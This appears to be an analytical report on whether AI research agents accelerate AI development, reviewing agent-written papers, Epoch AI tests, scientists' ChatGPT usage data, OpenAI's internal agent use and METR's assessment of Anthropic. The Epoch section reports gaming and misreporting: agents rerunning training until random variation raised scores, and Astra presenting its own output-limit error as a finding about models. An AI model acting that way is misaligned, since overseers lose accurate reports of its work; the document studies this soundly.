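They therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The trade publication R&D World quotes one author, David Africa, who called the experiments and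 methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like the directions the human authors had taken, but the agents abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance. Those reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

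The human graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, although a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

### Epoch AI's tests of recent models

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a single human invention. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

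On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. The gain also seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports barely mentioned the earlier work behind their methods, a fault Gupta and Pruthi had also found.

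Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. A lack of ideas alone therefore can't explain a low score. The agents had no internet access, so the test doesn't show how much they would gain from searching the literature.

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The best two met 65 percent of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these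 failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a system that has to choose between ideas.

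Given Fable 5.2's score, these limits may not be permanent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. But the main thing the models still lacked was the judgement to discard a first idea and look for a better one.

### When testing is cheap

An agent needs less judgement if it can test every idea. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the training code of a small language model, run a short training session and check whether the score improves. The forum post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* lists some changes that worked, such as new values for the constants that control how fast the model learns. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. Some of the gains came from changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so they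 may have been luck.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of work as a search through possible solutions. An agent modifies a program, measures the result and decides which version to modify next. A better combination of search strategy and types of modification raised the share of attempts that earned a medal in a set of data-science competitions from 39.6 to 47.7 percent. An agent can improve in this way without getting better at predicting which idea will work.

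This is already useful for some capabilities research, since developers often want to lower a known cost or raise a known score. But the agents that do this work write and run code. A deep-research agent that only reads can suggest what to try first, but the rest of the improvement comes from running experiments.

### What the mathematical proofs show

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI can have new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao at first described AI as working through a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". AI has since solved much harder ones. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

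These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. Even if every step of a proof recombines known techniques, specialists had failed for decades to find that combination. The weak ideas in the machine-learning studies therefore don't come from a general inability to find anything new.

But a mathematical idea is much easier to check than one in machine learning. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and that by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A system can generate thousands of arguments that fail and keep the one that passes. In machine learning, someone has to train models to find out whether a method works, and the result may be due to chance or may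 hold only for small models. Computing power limits how many of these tests a laboratory can run.

Mathematicians had also stated the problems in advance. A machine-learning researcher often has to decide what to ask and what evidence would settle it, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at this. The mathematical results probably carry over best to AI research that resembles mathematics, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks compute with. A faster method speeds up training, and a program can check that it gives correct answers.

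### How AI could change which questions scientists choose

An AI that never had a new idea could still influence research by making some discoveries more valuable than others. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, analyses this with a model in which all possible questions lie on a line and similar questions are close together. Scientists have answered a few of them. Decision-makers, the people who apply the knowledge, have to estimate the rest. In a gap of length X between two known answers, the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of an estimate at distance d from the nearest one is

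d(X − d) / X

Uncertainty is therefore greatest in the middle of the gap. Decision-makers act on an estimate only if its variance is no higher than a threshold, q.

Scientists in the model earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries help decision-makers. A scientist who answers a question at distance d beyond the last known one, for d up to 3q, creates a benefit of

d − d² / (6q)

The first term is the new ground covered, and the second is the loss from estimating the answers in between. The benefit peaks at a distance of 3q. More distant questions are harder to answer, so scientists choose a distance between 2q and 3q.

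Gans then gives decision-makers an AI that interpolates. If two known points are no further apart than the AI's range, it answers every question between them perfectly; otherwise it gives no help. A discovery within that range of the last known point has a benefit of d, because nothing is lost to estimation.

Suppose q is 1 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the scientist goes a distance of 3 and creates a benefit of 1.5. If the AI's range is 1, staying within it yields a benefit of only 1, so the scientist ignores the AI and still goes 3. If the range is 2, staying within it yields a benefit of 2, so the scientist goes only 2. If the range is 4, the scientist goes 4. Better AI therefore makes research less adventurous at first and more adventurous later. This dip in distance disappears if research is expensive enough.

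The model also applies to gaps inside existing knowledge. Suppose two known points are 3 apart and the AI's range is 2. The AI can't answer any question between them, but a discovery at the midpoint splits the gap into two gaps of 1.5, and the AI can then answer every question in both. This gives scientists a strong reason to look for such midpoints.

In machine learning, the decision-maker might be an engineer choosing settings for a model whose size lies between two tested sizes. If AI can predict the right settings only when the tested sizes are close together, researchers have a reason to space their experiments more closely. Gans regards even the cautious phase as efficient, because decision-makers get more out of each discovery.

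There is some evidence that research is narrowing. Evans analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT's release, ideas became less varied and claims of no effect became much rarer. That fits the cautious phase, but much else changed in those years. The model also leaves out any help that AI gives to scientists themselves, so it predicts the direction of research better than its pace. It also assumes that AI can only fill gaps, which has become less plausible since 2025 because of the mathematical proofs.

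### How much an idea is worth

The two studies by Si and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time is at stake in premise 1. Experts took 5.5 hours on average to write down an idea and 103 hours to carry one out, so an agent that instantly supplied equally good ideas would save about 5 percent of the total time. The real figure may be higher, since researchers often develop a serious idea over weeks, but most of the work still comes after the proposal.

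Better judgement would save far more time. If one idea in four succeeds, each success takes about 412 hours of work. A tool that raised the success rate to one in two would cut that to 206 hours.

As of December 2026, deep-research agents are much better at producing plausible proposals than at picking the ones that will work. Premise 1 is therefore only weakly true for ideas. A researcher can get a useful list of candidates in minutes, but has to check which are already published and decide which are worth testing. Models trained specifically to predict which ideas will work could change this, but they would depend more on records of past experiments than on better reading.

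## What scientists and machine-learning researchers use the tools for

Deep-research agents can affect the pace of AI progress only if AI researchers use them (premise 2). The best records of use come from the organisations that run the tools, because they can count users' messages. But message counts are weak evidence of how much the tools help. One researcher might send hundreds of messages asking for summaries of ten new papers every morning, and still read all ten. Another might gain more from a single question, by learning that someone has already tried a planned method and dropping a project that would have taken three months.

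Use (how often people use a tool) is therefore distinct from reliance (whether their decisions depend on its answers) and effect (whether the tool changes their results or lets them finish sooner). Premise 2 requires only use, but the later premises also require an effect.

### What 1,819 academic scientists asked ChatGPT

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives academic researchers free access to ChatGPT. The data cover 580,186 scientific messages sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That is about 319 per scientist, or nine a day, though a few heavy users may account for many of them. The total includes messages to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

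Reading and knowledge acquisition made up 27.7 percent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 26.9 percent. Requests for the AI to carry out a whole research project by itself made up 0.4 percent.

These percentages are averages across people, so light users count as much as heavy ones. For example, if reading accounts for 100 of one scientist's 1,000 messages (10 percent) and 10 of another's 20 (50 percent), the average is 30 percent, even though only about 11 percent of their combined messages concern reading.

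To protect the scientists' privacy, Liao and colleagues saw only the labels that an automatic classifier gave the messages, not the messages themselves, as the Chinese technology site 智东西 reports in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Each label named a research activity, such as reading literature, writing code or analysing data. Nobody could check the labels by hand, a limitation that outside researchers raised in *Nature*'s coverage, which 许 (2026) summarises in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Many messages are hard to classify. If a user pastes in a paper's description of a training method and asks why their own version keeps failing, the message could reasonably count as reading, coding or data analysis.

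The reading category is also broader than literature synthesis. It probably includes questions about what a term means as well as requests for a cited review. The published percentages don't show how many messages went to a deep-research agent.

Other counts show a different mix of uses. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026, in which reading made up more than 35 percent of scientific requests to ChatGPT, and software development nearly 30 percent of Codex use. It also cites a study of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, where data analysis and modelling made up 42 percent and research communication 14 percent. Some of this variation may come from how each team defined its categories. Reading may not be the leading use of AI in science generally, even though it is a leading use of ChatGPT.

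### Asking what to investigate

About 68 percent of the scientists used ChatGPT or Codex to explore or improve research ideas. Scientists counted toward this figure if they sent at least three such messages during the study, about 1 percent of the average scientist's total. The practice is therefore widespread, but the threshold is too low to show that it takes up much time. In the June and July data, ideas and hypotheses accounted for 7 percent of ChatGPT requests.

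According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in about 36 percent of their messages about ideas. In another 35 percent they asked for help with a specific problem, and in 23 percent they asked the AI to propose the research question. The classifier could not categorise the rest. Liao and colleagues found that scientists still looking for a direction often asked the AI what to investigate, while those with a particular question in mind usually asked it to refine or evaluate that question.

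Evaluation is risky to delegate because general-purpose models have done poorly at telling good research ideas from bad ones, though a scientist may ask for an opinion and then ignore it. 许 reports that Liao told *Nature* that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Until that is known, the 68 percent figure is evidence only that scientists use the tools.

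### What a sample of enrolled users can show

The scientists had all applied for the programme. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, representing up to 65,000 researchers, and a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 places. A lottery makes the winners similar to the other eligible applicants, but not to scientists who never applied. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of scientists use AI, but it is better evidence of what keen users do with free access to strong models.

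A sample of enthusiasts may represent machine-learning researchers fairly well, and better than it represents, say, geologists, because people who build language models are presumably more willing than most scientists to try one. But the programme is for academics, so it leaves out researchers at AI companies. The message counts also exclude participants' use of other companies' tools.

OpenAI has an interest in the results. Liao is a paid contractor for the company, and Shan and Chatterji work there, though Chatterji also has a post at Duke University. On the day OpenAI published its summary of the study, it also announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would expand the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers. This gives the company a reason to emphasise favourable findings, such as the finding that 98 percent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery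 in their field. That figure measures optimism, because respondents were asked about an imaginary discovery that would take ten years without AI.

But some findings are less flattering. In the same survey, the most common difficulty, named by 45.4 percent of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct the output. The message counts are also harder to slant than opinions, although OpenAI chose the categories.

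### Computer science and AI

In January 2026 OpenAI published *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, a broader analysis of a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2025. It counted messages as advanced if they were oriented toward research and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. Advanced messages on science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million a week to nearly 8.4 million over the year, and by January about 1.3 million people a week were sending them. On average, these users asked for an overview of a subject nine times a week, compared with 1.5 times for typical users. They also sent coding messages nearly 12 times as often as typical users.

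Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reports that computer science, data science and AI together made up the leading area of advanced research use. Axios received the underlying report exclusively and has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. These fields may rank first because more people work in them, so the ranking doesn't show that a computer scientist is more likely than a physicist to use ChatGPT. The category is also wide enough to include designing databases or applying a standard model to hospital records, which doesn't make AI more capable.

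Haddad and colleagues took 30,000 queries from the logs of Ai2's literature tools and had a language model label each one by purpose and field. Computer-science queries were the most likely to ask for ideas, and history queries were the least likely. One reason may be that a computer scientist can often test a suggestion the same afternoon by writing some code, but the logs don't record users' motives.

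In the November survey, 28 percent of computer scientists expected AI to cut the imaginary ten-year discovery to less than three years, compared with 22 percent of all respondents, 31 percent in mathematics and statistics, and 10 percent in engineering. The samples for individual fields must be small, however. If the 250 respondents were spread evenly across the seven fields that Liao and colleagues compared, about 36 would be computer scientists, and 28 percent of them is ten people. The margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points either way, so computer scientists may be no more optimistic than other respondents.

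Premise 2 is very likely true of academic researchers. More than a million people a week use one product for advanced research, with AI and its neighbouring fields leading that use, and it would be surprising if none of those people worked on capabilities. The evidence doesn't show how many do, because none of these analyses separates capabilities research from safety research. There is even less evidence about independent researchers. OpenAI's academic programme doesn't cover them, and the Asta logs may well include them but don't identify them.

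### How far researchers depend on the answers

How people follow up on an answer is one sign of reliance. Liao and colleagues found that the average scientist followed up 31.8 percent of requests by asking for clarification, checking or a revision. They counted only the scientist's next scientific message in the same conversation, within seven days. Within the same type of task, these follow-ups were more common when the request needed more scientific expertise.

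The other two-thirds of requests are hard to interpret, because a scientist who doesn't reply may have accepted the answer, checked it against the original paper, or decided it was useless. Follow-ups are ambiguous too, since asking for a revision can mean that the user cares enough about the answer to improve it. The measure is therefore better evidence that scientists stay involved than of how much they trust the AI.

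Behaviour on Asta is consistent with fairly light reliance. The median session with its report-writing tool lasted eight minutes, including about two spent waiting for the report. The remaining six minutes are enough to skim a report and open a few citations, but not to read the papers behind it. However, some users returned to old reports. More experienced users also opened more of the supporting evidence, which suggests that experience makes users more careful or that careful users are more likely to keep using the tools.

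The figures on repeat use conflict. Haddad and colleagues write in one passage that about 40 percent of users made at least two queries. In another, they write that twice as many users made several queries as made only one, which would be about 67 percent. The lower figure would mean that most users tried the tools only once.

Many people also used Asta like a search engine. Even among experienced users, the most common queries were short strings of keywords and broad requests to explore a topic. Getting a list of papers from Asta instead of Google Scholar doesn't necessarily change the rest of a researcher's work. But queries to the report-writing tool averaged 37 words, compared with about five on Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine, and some users pasted in whole paragraphs of a draft.

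Peer review is a clearer case of reliance, because reviewers help decide which papers get published. According to 许, more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, even though many journals restrict or ban the practice. Such use is hard to detect from outside. The ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann points to a similar gap in writing, where most journals allow AI if authors declare it but few authors do. Counting these declarations would probably give far too low an estimate of AI use in machine learning.

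### Whether the research itself changes

Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, on a narrower range of topics. The comparison doesn't establish that AI tripled their output, because ambitious researchers with large teams may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner. "Using AI" can also mean training a program to classify telescope images, which has little to do with reading the literature.

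The narrowing fits Evans's finding that scientific ideas became less varied after ChatGPT's release. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, worries that scientists who get ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. In capabilities research, this could speed up work on already popular problems while delaying the discovery of different approaches. Growth in the number of papers would then be a poor measure of how much faster the field was moving.

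Bianchini and Coroama looked for changes inside research teams by comparing the contribution statements in 117,211 PLOS ONE papers published between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires authors to state who did which of 14 kinds of work, from forming the idea to writing the draft. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of people contributing to each task fell below its earlier trend, particularly for forming ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Individual researchers also took on a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with their co-authors.

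Their explanation is that a language model can supply knowledge that once had to come from a colleague. Developing an idea might take one person who knows the subject, another who knows the methods and a third who knows the literature of a neighbouring field. If a chatbot can partly fill in for the third, fewer people need to take part. The changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together. Teams whose members had all worked together before changed much less, perhaps because they had already settled who does what.

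This is more informative than a message count because it concerns how people organised their work. But Bianchini and Coroama know only when each paper came out, not whether its authors used AI, and other changes after 2022 could have contributed. PLOS ONE also covers many sciences, while machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. A smaller group may also do a task no faster than a larger one, even if it frees people for other work.

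The scientists in OpenAI's programme estimate that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. In the survey, which allowed up to three answers, 51.8 percent said a shortage of time or staff limited their research, the most common answer. A tool that reads papers could ease that shortage if reading takes up enough of the working week. It does little about funding, which 43.8 percent chose, or difficulty validating or reproducing results, which 25.5 percent chose.

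OpenAI's lottery could provide much stronger evidence of an effect. The first places went to eligible applicants chosen at random, so a later comparison of winners' and losers' papers would largely avoid the bias that arises because keen and productive people adopt AI sooner. It would still understate the effect of AI itself, because applicants who lost could pay for ChatGPT or use a competing tool.

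## What frontier developers report about their own use

OpenAI's study of academic scientists leaves out the researchers who train the leading models. Two companies have given outsiders some idea of how these researchers use AI. OpenAI published measurements of its own research staff in September and November 2026. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, examine its internal data over eleven weeks that autumn.

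Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI help in general, which includes writing code, running experiments and monitoring training runs as well as synthesising literature.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached this goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

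At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

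A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November and put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. These figures include people who build research infrastructure or manage projects, whom OpenAI also counts as researchers.

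Most of this use goes through the coding agent Codex, though it isn't necessarily all coding. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, and that it had largely replaced ChatGPT for work. A researcher who used to ask ChatGPT for an overview of recent papers now probably asks Codex. Lawyers use Codex too. The median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many.

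### Where reading would show up

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. The list includes studying other people's work, under analysis, and research ideas, under design. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, and OpenAI highlighted the increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

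This measure probably understates reading. An agent that reads 37 papers, or about 300,000 words, may write only a 3,000-word report, whereas an agent fixing a stubborn bug can write more than that in failed attempts. If the measure counts only output, the literature review looks like the smaller job. Planning has the same problem, since a one-paragraph plan can commit a team to months of work. But OpenAI also states that people still make the high-level decisions, so planning's small share is probably accurate.

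Technical help, which grew, is the closest thing in the September report to literature synthesis. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead.

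To answer such a question, an agent presumably has to read documentation, error logs and code, and piece together what a colleague would otherwise have explained. Bianchini and Coroama suspected that language models similarly supply academic teams with knowledge that used to come from a co-author. But the material at OpenAI is private, so neither Elicit nor Asta could have read it. Some of the most useful reading that AI does for frontier developers may therefore be reading that public research tools can't do.

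### What a 46 percent success rate is worth

The November report also estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 percent. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for inference code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

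These differences in success rate can determine whether an agent saves any time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, briefing the agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 79 percent, the expected time falls from three hours to about one hour and 23 minutes. At 46 percent, it falls to about two hours and 22 minutes. At 25 percent, the agent saves no time.

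The example is too pessimistic in some ways. A failed attempt may contain something useful, and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. A little guidance can also turn a failing attempt into a success. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. On the other hand, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail.

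These success rates may include few literature reviews. In September, OpenAI's automated classifier covered only tasks whose outcome it could establish. It is much harder to tell whether a review missed an important paper than whether a program runs or a training job has crashed, so the classifier would probably exclude many reviews or judge them by superficial signs. Checking a review also takes longer than checking most code, because a polished report can contain errors that can be found only by reading the original papers. If checking took 90 minutes instead of 45, an agent would have to succeed more than half the time to save any time on a three-hour task.

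### Why activity is not progress

Agent hours, tokens, lines of code and experiments are easy to count, but they don't measure how much researchers have learned or how much better their models have become. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these counts.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures running time. It equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, and it includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. An agent that watches a training run for ten hours overnight and reports one fault logs ten hours, though a person might have done the same job by glancing at a chart five times. Twenty agents that try the same repair for an hour each log 20 hours, even if only one of the repairs is needed.

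Token counts and spending have a similar weakness, because failed attempts add as much to both as successful ones do. Usage valued at list prices can also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model or let a model reason for longer. The fourfold rise in the median between August and November therefore doesn't mean researchers received four times as much help.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model considered by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR don't share.

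Much depends on what the extra code is for. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on everything else, including reading, choosing what to test and interpreting results. If every project needs a fixed amount of both, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. Code output could grow eightfold if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the job, which is unlikely, or if researchers now write more code per project.

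More code per project may still be useful. In the discussion of Kwa's argument, one commenter describes testing more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before. Researchers in that position make progress faster, though by less than the increase in code would suggest. They may also read less, because someone who can test an idea in an hour has little reason to spend an afternoon checking whether another group has already tried it. Coding agents could therefore make literature tools less valuable, at least for experiments that are quick to run.

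Experiments are even closer to research results, and in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers would probably have run more experiments anyway. Experiments also vary in value.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, GPU use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved to other models, whose use rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2 percent, even though many researchers had to give up the work they had planned. Total GPU hours are therefore a poor measure of how much the restriction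 disrupted research.

In a July note, METR (2026) separates AI's contribution to research inputs from any acceleration in the output, meaning what new models can do. The output matters more for the acceleration objection, but nobody can observe an improvement until it appears in a model. Human work and computing power also contribute to that improvement, so someone has to estimate their effects before crediting AI with the rest.

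### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure output. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores came from models Anthropic had not released.

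Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment for such work and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but only part of the reasoning behind them.

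The main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those with clear answers, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the result may not carry over to more complex real-world work. Working out what a set of contradictory papers shows is an example of such work.

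The public evidence rests mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic keeps its own version for its released and unreleased models. METR estimated that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

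Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

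The evidence thus supports an acceleration fairly well, but not a particular size. Outsiders have one index, which can be defensibly analysed in several ways, and METR's assurance that the evidence they can't see points in the same direction. That assurance deserves some weight because METR has no financial stake in the answer. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

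### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI help, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the explanation.

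Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent and puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computing power bought for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of this computing power, since they would otherwise have to wait for results. METR's point about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because computing power for experiments is a separate input. But if Anthropic bought the extra power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the resulting acceleration.

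The research multiplier is the pace of research with AI help divided by the pace without it. The table gives the multiplier that each view implies, on the simple assumption that AI's share of the speedup would disappear without AI. The baseline is the pace before October 2025, so the multipliers leave out any help AI was already giving then.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Multiplier if AI caused 80 percent of the increase | Multiplier if AI caused 50 percent |
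|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2 times | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 times | 2.14 | 1.50 |

Even METR's central estimates imply a multiplier of about 1.7, below the factor of two in the headlines. Tadepalli's view implies at most 1.33 for the same overall pace.

These figures are far lower than the one Anthropic's employees give informally, which is that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the lower and higher figures are compatible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

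A model's abilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power doesn't change, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Researchers would also use up the easier improvements sooner and the later ones take more work, which brings Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times.

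Each step relies on a rough assumption, and the agreement with the employees' figure may be a coincidence. But the argument shows how a large gain in researchers' productivity can lead to a smaller gain in overall progress. Under the same square-root rule, a literature tool that made researchers 10 percent more productive would speed up the search for better methods by about 5 percent, and overall progress by less than that.

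### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic had been more cautious about its own speed a few months earlier. In a public risk report in August, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version seen by METR, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

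According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as below two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could also have described a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

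That threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra summarises it as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, where automation is plausibly the cause. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

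In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for using a staff survey, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The autumn assessment is more convincing because it uses test scores as well as opinions. But it combines everything AI does for Anthropic into one number, and readers can't tell from a test score whether a better training method came from faster coding, more experiments or a paper that an agent found.

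### Premise 2 inside the companies

Premise 2 is almost certainly true at OpenAI. Nearly everyone there uses an agent that can read papers as well as write code, the median researcher's usage costs thousands of dollars a day, and the company wants its staff to use more. At least some of them very likely ask it about the literature. Anthropic's researchers also have strong internal models and probably use them in much the same way. Other developers may have different habits.

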